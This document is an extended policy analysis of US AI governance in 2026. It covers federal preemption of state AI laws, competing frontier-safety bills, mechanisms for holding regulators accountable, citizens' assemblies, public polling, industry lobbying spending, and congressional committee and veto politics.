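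Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, therefore relied on lawsuits and money. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify those laws. The task force started in January, but the department's review was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

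In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for the power the order lacked. Its framework would stop states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers when other people use their products to break the law. States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The limit on penalties could matter a great deal after a catastrophe, because the person using the model might well be a criminal or terrorist.

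The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July by proposing a policy statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement cannot settle that question, because courts decide for themselves what federal law overrides.

The Colorado law concerned automated decisions in areas such as hiring, not frontier safety. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although state leaders had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024. By late November 2026, none of these federal efforts had produced a ruling that a state AI law must give way.

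### The terms on offer

Since only Congress can settle the matter, the wording of the bills is important.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models | Ends after three years unless Congress renews it; states can regulate how people use AI |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Laws on the same frontier safety risks | Only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place |
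| Anthropic's framework, June | Laws on specific functions, such as testing, licensing evaluators and related reporting | Only if federal law matches or exceeds the framework's strongest measures; state liability claims survive |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws and rules on AI users, children and state purchasing survive |
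| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Weaker state laws | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, December | No stronger state laws | Stronger state laws survive |

The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked more state law than its federal rules replaced. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could cover all three state frontier laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that it would also block a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The federal audit and transparency rules would have expired after three years along with the freeze on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could then have regulated again, but the country might have had to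 rebuild its AI rules from scratch.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. According to Roll Call (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the minimum set by states into a federal maximum.

The July FRONTIER Act's preemption was narrower. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as covering the same functions that the bill would regulate. It would still have prevented a state from requiring a stricter audit if the federal one proved weak.

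Anthropic's June condition would prevent that by requiring Congress to pass a strong law first. Its framework also says courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states, and that obeying federal law should not protect a company from state lawsuits. Anthropic's October draft bill looks too weak to meet the June condition, yet according to Baker Botts it would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's promised revision should also cover the preemption clause.

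None of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. But that choice may make a law harder to pass, because preemption is the main thing that industry and many Republicans would gain in return for binding federal rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, and Londono argues that a federal AI law must preempt state law to be worthwhile. If the bills fail, the states keep their laws, but no regulator gains a blocking authority designed for frontier AI.

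Another problem with Trahan's revision is that somebody must decide which state laws are stronger. California's 15-day deadline is plainly weaker than a 72-hour one. A state law that makes companies publish more about a model's weaknesses is harder to classify, because it informs the public but may also help attackers. Displacing weaker laws could also take away the states' role in enforcement, unless Congress lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules.

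### A precedent from chemical safety

Chemical regulation is a test of how state and federal rules can work together. For decades after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted very few existing chemicals, and several states passed their own restrictions. When Congress rewrote the act in 2016, it made most preemption of state law depend on federal action on each chemical. A state generally loses the power to restrict a chemical once the EPA finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule on it. Even then, the state loses that power only for the uses and risks that the agency considered.

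The EPA took nearly eight years after the reform to issue the first ban based on its new evaluations. That ban, in March 2024, covered the last type of asbestos in use in the United States. New York limited 1,4-dioxane, a likely carcinogen, in laundry detergents and other cleaning products from the end of 2022, almost two years before the EPA completed its full evaluation of the chemical. National brands stayed on sale in New York by changing their formulas or obtaining temporary waivers. If Congress had displaced state law on the day it passed the reform, New York could not have set its limit on 1,4-dioxane.

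The reform also bars states from adding new restrictions on most high-priority chemicals while the EPA evaluates those chemicals, which can take about three years. New York could act because Congress had exempted the first ten chemicals from this pause. An AI law that froze state rules while CAISI developed its tests would repeat this mistake in an industry that changes much faster.

The chemical law is good evidence for waiting until federal rules work before replacing state rules. It is weaker evidence for letting stricter state rules stand permanently, because a state usually needs a waiver to go beyond a finished EPA restriction. AI developers would also find it harder than detergent makers to make a separate version for one state.

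That difficulty matters much less for rules on publication, incident reports and audits, which do not require a developer to change its model. Congress could permanently let states set stricter requirements in these areas at little cost to companies. State rules on how to train a model or whether to release it would affect the whole country, so the case for a single federal decision is much stronger for those rules, provided the federal regulator is already operating.

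## How the public could hold a regulator to account

Unelected specialists will apply the rules, whether Congress or the states write them. Voters can still control those specialists, but only if the public can see a decision and the reasons for it, somebody outside the agency and the company can contest it, and somebody can impose consequences if it was a bad one.

The table applies these tests to any overseer, whether a public agency or a private assessor. The last row is based on the July text, as described in the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

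| Design | Can the public see the decision and reasons? | Can an outsider contest it? | Who could act against the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No duty to publish audits | No procedure | The company, by replacing its auditor |
| Executive Order 14409 | No; the test is classified and the framework unpublished | No right to enforce the order in court | The president; Congress through hearings |
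| OpenAI's blueprint | Mostly; developers publish CAISI's findings and their response | No procedure | The Cabinet official above CAISI; Congress through its budget |
| Anthropic's June framework | Mostly; evaluators publish their reviews, but incident reports are exempt from public records laws | Civil society advises on which developers to cover; only developers get a fast appeal | Judges; the agency, if an evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest |
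| FRONTIER Act, July text | Partly; companies publish redacted audits, and Congress receives emergency orders | Anyone can comment on draft rules; only the developer can demand a hearing on an order | Judges; Congress; the Under Secretary, who licenses verification organizations |

Developers can contest decisions more easily than the public can. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company can challenge an order suspending its model, but nobody has an equivalent right to challenge the Secretary for ignoring a warning and leaving a model on sale. Officials would therefore have more reason to fear acting wrongly than failing to act.

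Nuclear law corrects part of this imbalance by letting people request a hearing if a reactor license may affect their interests. The MONITOR Act would create a similar licensing decision for AI models. Congress could let states and operators of critical infrastructure contest an approval, with a short deadline so that objections don't delay a model for years.

### Comments, inspectors and whistleblowers

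Public comment lets outsiders object before a rule takes effect, but companies are better at using it. In 2006 the political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not appear to do so for other groups.

The White House gave companies an even larger advantage in 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House sent its draft standards for reviewing models to the frontier developers subject to the review and asked for their feedback, but did not release a public draft.

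The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI records that a public comment process would not reveal, and find out whether anyone had altered a test result. But presidents can remove inspectors general, and President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them.

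The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is better protected. The FRONTIER Act would have it report every year on whether verification organizations were independent of the AI industry. Congress could extend that review to the Under Secretary's office, since a private evaluator's honest report achieves little if officials ignore it.

Employees can often tell these investigators where to look. The draft Great American AI Act protected whistleblowers throughout the industry and prevented companies from making employees sign those rights away, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its sponsors dropped that protection from the FRONTIER Act, so an employee could use the bill's confidential reporting channel and then lose their job for it. Restoring the dropped section looks like one of the easiest improvements Congress could make.

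### Why some people want more than elections and agencies

Testers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but experiments cannot determine whether faster medical research justifies a 0.1% chance of mass death, or how fast AI should advance if speed brings both wealth and danger. People who agree about all the evidence could still disagree about these questions.

Elections give voters only a crude way to answer questions about values. A voter might want slower AI development but prefer the other party on taxes, and a member of Congress cannot tell from the vote which issue mattered. Agencies have no special authority on these questions. The political scientist Allison Stanger argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) that private firms and secretive officials are making choices of constitutional importance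 without involving citizens.

Congress has good reason to set the acceptable level of risk itself. Legislators settle such questions all the time, as when they decide how much pollution law should cost industry, and voters can remove members who choose badly. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the decision to private verification organizations. They would have to decide how much risk of death a given benefit can justify, which is the judgment they are least entitled to make for everyone else.

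### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. The scale is based on the levels used for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine. The paper's example is a set of rules about how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
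|---|---|
| L0 | The company or regulator writes them alone |
| L1 | A public process gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | The process writes complete rules, which take effect unless the authority changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The rules are binding if they are feasible and within the agreed subject |
| L4 | A condition set in advance, such as a new model's deployment, automatically starts a binding process |
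| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

A higher level is not always better, because a badly informed group could make a binding mistake. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also judge the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself to the result, and the public's trust. A good process, for instance, has representative and informed members and can withstand manipulation.

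In Anthropic's 2023 Collective Constitutional AI experiment, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. Anthropic used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in a model it sold. The experiment was roughly L1, at the lower end of the scale, because the company chose the subject and decided what to do with the results.

The scale suits a company better than a federal agency because it measures the power that a single authority gives up. A federal agency already answers to Congress and the courts, and Ovadya and colleagues count elections as a democratic process. Moving an agency from L0 to L3 might still be worthwhile, but it could take power away from officials whom voters already indirectly control.

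### One Project's proposal

Some campaigners want the public to have much more than an advisory role. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that citizens set the rules for AI, direct public spending, receive a share of the wealth, and own governing stakes in large AI companies. One Project was co-founded by Justin Rosenstein, a co-founder of the software company Asana.

Citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people chosen by lottery, would decide which risks are unacceptable and what companies owe the public. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would turn those decisions into standards, which national governments would enforce, partly by controlling advanced chips.

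Separating goals from technical standards is useful even to someone who rejects public ownership or a global agency. A group of citizens could tell Congress or CAISI how much risk they would accept, and engineers could work out how to measure it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A typical assembly has five stages.

1. The organizers invite a large random sample of people. If they write to 20,000 households and 4% volunteer, they have 800 candidates.
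2. A second lottery picks perhaps 100 of the volunteers so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Paying members and covering childcare helps to include people who could not otherwise attend.
3. Members receive briefings and question experts who disagree with one another.
4. They discuss the choices in small groups with trained facilitators, then draft recommendations and vote.
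5. The government or company that commissioned the assembly responds.

Unlike an open consultation, an assembly chooses its participants by lottery. Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents online what their area should become over the next 25 years, and Stanger reports that nearly 8,000 people took part and proposed 4,000 ideas. That is a large turnout for a county of about 150,000, but people with strong views or spare time may have been much more likely to join. A lottery reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people who accept an invitation may care more about AI than those who don't.

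A small assembly is also a rough guide to what the whole country would think. If 60% of informed Americans would support a rule, then in 95% of perfectly random groups of 100, between about 50% and 70% of members would support it. Congress could reasonably rely on a vote of 85 to 15, but it would learn little from a vote of 52 to 48.

Congress probably could not make an assembly's decision legally binding on its own. The Constitution limits who may appoint people to positions of significant federal power, and it does not allow them to be chosen by lottery. But Congress could require the Under Secretary to publish the assembly's recommendation as a draft rule and to explain any departure from it. This would come close to L2, and a court could reject an explanation that made no sense.

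### What assemblies have achieved

Taiwan provides one of the best examples of public deliberation on AI. In 2024, after a wave of investment scams using deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), its digital ministry recruited a demographically representative group of 447 people through a text-message lottery. They met online to discuss how platforms should respond.

Many participants first wanted the government to make platforms reveal how their algorithms work, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the disadvantages. Nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months, the government wrote related duties into its anti-fraud law, which made platforms responsible for fraudulent advertisements and required disclosure of deepfakes.

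The drop in support suggests that people did more than repeat their first reaction. It doesn't show that their later opinions were better, since a one-sided briefing could also move opinion by 27 points. The new law is stronger evidence that the process mattered, although a government facing a wave of fraud might have passed something similar anyway.

Stanger also cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who says that trust in government rose from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020. This is weak evidence for assemblies, because Taiwan's successful early response to Covid also came in 2020.

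Texas tried something similar on a technical question in the late 1990s. Eight electric utilities each brought together about 200 randomly chosen customers, who did not need engineering expertise, to discuss how to meet future demand. On average, the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Regulators and utilities used the results in their plans, and in 1999 the state required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity.

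The timing of a citizens' panel can matter as much as the quality of its discussion. In early 2024, while holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked 60 randomly selected citizens for their views on AI. Negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December, so the panel could not influence its main provisions.

### Speed, secrecy and weak follow-through

Developers release models every few months, too often for an assembly to review each one. One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, but France's climate convention took about nine months. Supporters could instead ask assemblies to set standing limits. An assembly might decide what chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and a new one might meet when models passed a capability threshold that Congress had set in advance. Officials would still handle emergencies.

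Secrecy is a harder problem. One Project compares an assembly to Congress, which sets a framework without approving individual military missions. But some members of Congress can read classified reports on those missions, and 100 people chosen by lottery normally could not. An assembly could decide how much risk to accept without learning how to make a pathogen, but it would need an inspector or a congressional committee with clearances to check whether officials were telling the truth about the risk.

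Organizers can also influence the answer by choosing the question. If CAISI asked how quickly companies should release models after testing, members might never discuss whether to build some of those models at all. Letting the agency choose all the experts would make this worse. An independent board with critics and supporters of the industry could approve the question and the briefings, and members could have the right to call their own witnesses. The organizers should publish the materials so that outsiders can judge them.

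Governments often ignore what citizens' assemblies recommend. The recommendations of France's climate convention were not binding, although One Project describes them that way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and dropped or weakened many others. The members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

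Ireland had better results by involving the whole electorate. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and the following year 66% of voters approved the constitutional change that allowed it. The United States has no national referendum, so an American assembly would depend on Congress or an agency to act on its recommendations. If officials had no duty even to reply, its members could end up more cynical than before.

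### What voters want

In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, who do not give the sample size. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. The poll question combined AI and data centres, so the 56% could include both people angry about electricity bills and people afraid of losing control of AI. The poll shows that many voters cared about the industry, but not that they wanted the government to license models.

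A more relevant poll on the pace of development, conducted in September by AP and the research centre NORC, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Even this does not show support for a particular law, because people can dislike the pace without wanting officials to control it.

In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Gallup did not specify how much slower development would be or what downsides the delay might have, so the 80% may include people who would reject a year-long pause.

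People can support AI rules without trusting the government to carry them out. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Since 58% and 62% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have both feared weak regulation and doubted that the government could regulate well.

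Pew's survey is old for this subject, and the hacking incidents and federal interventions of 2026 may have changed opinion in either direction. But it suggests that voters could support a regulator without trusting what it says. Such voters would care more about published reasons and an outside check than about giving the regulator broad powers.

This distrust may also explain the interest in citizens' panels. One Project, which campaigns for these panels, cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported having them help set AI rules, with similar support among Trump, Biden and swing voters. One Project does not give the question wording. Many respondents had probably never heard of such panels, and their support might fall if one reached a conclusion they disliked.

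### Money and access

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on opposing sides of the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours a single national framework with light regulation, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections.

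Critics of the whole industry have much less money. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier development, launched a seven-figure campaign in early December, according to AP. Even if the campaign cost just under $10 million, that would be about half of Anthropic's single donation.

Lobbying continues between elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million, though Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

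Spending totals do not measure how much influence the money bought. Companies can influence a law without changing who wins elections. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier safety law, won a seat in the House, and the new majority is more interested in regulation than the old one. But a new member who wants to regulate AI needs draft wording and technical advice, and developers can supply both within days.

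Khan notes that OpenAI offered Congress a complete framework in June, the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic's private draft bill served the same purpose. Neither company hid its general aims, and it would be foolish to write technical rules without asking the people who build the models. But legislators may start from a company's text and argue over its details without considering designs that the company left out.

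Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a third framework on July 14. It proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by the stockbrokers it regulates. Developers would submit models for tests of cyber, biological and deception capabilities, and would eventually have to pass these tests before releasing a model in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a regulator of this kind.

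Stanger considers the proposal much better than improvised intervention but objects that companies would be creating their own overseer. Facebook's Oversight Board illustrates the risk. The company set it up in 2020 to review content decisions, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. But in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its speech rules without consulting the board.

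Comparing FINRA to Facebook's board is somewhat unfair to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can overturn its penalties, while no public agency oversees Facebook's board. Whether a similar body for AI deserved Stanger's criticism would depend mostly on whether Congress gave a public agency similar control over it and required the body to publish the reasons for its decisions.

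### The new Congress and a dispute over committees

Democrats will take over both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They will then control the committees that can issue subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations members have promised, including into Nvidia's chip sales and federal use of surveillance technology.

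Democrats disagree about whether AI needs its own committee. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked for a bipartisan one (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). On November 19, Colorado Senator Hickenlooper (2026) proposed something similar in a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Hickenlooper also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement.

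Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within 100 days, as International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports. The joint committee would have supplemented existing committees without taking over their power to write laws. Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 and has not taken a position, according to Lau and colleagues.

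Some incoming House committee chairs have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wants to see details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Cruz hoped the parties would agree on catastrophic risk.

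A dedicated congressional committee would be most useful for overseeing secret work. After intelligence scandals in the 1970s, each chamber created a permanent committee with cleared staff to oversee the intelligence agencies. An AI committee built the same way could read CAISI's classified findings, compare them with what officials told the public, and notice if the findings changed after a call from the White House. Without the power to write legislation, it would have to persuade another committee to act.

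A regulator would also need to do as much of its work as possible in public. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI, where senators heard from technology executives and others. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because the press and the public could not follow the proposals or see why they were needed. Republican opposition may have mattered more, but public hearings would at least let voters see what each company asked for.

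### The president's veto

President Trump resists measures that might slow the industry. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 co-sponsors, from both parties, in November.

Democrats might avoid a veto by aligning their proposals with the White House's March framework, an option Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described to AP. The framework covers children, electricity costs and intellectual property, but it would also restrict state laws, and an agreement built around it might leave out binding safety rules.

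Supporters could instead attach AI oversight to a bill that is hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of Congress are already trying to add chip export controls to this year's version. But the new Congress will probably not pass its first annual defence bill until late 2027.

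Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and request GAO reviews without the president's signature. A committee could demand CAISI's unpublished assessments in January and ask its former directors why they left. But the administration could refuse, and the courts are slow to settle such disputes. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after that Congress had ended and Trump had left office.
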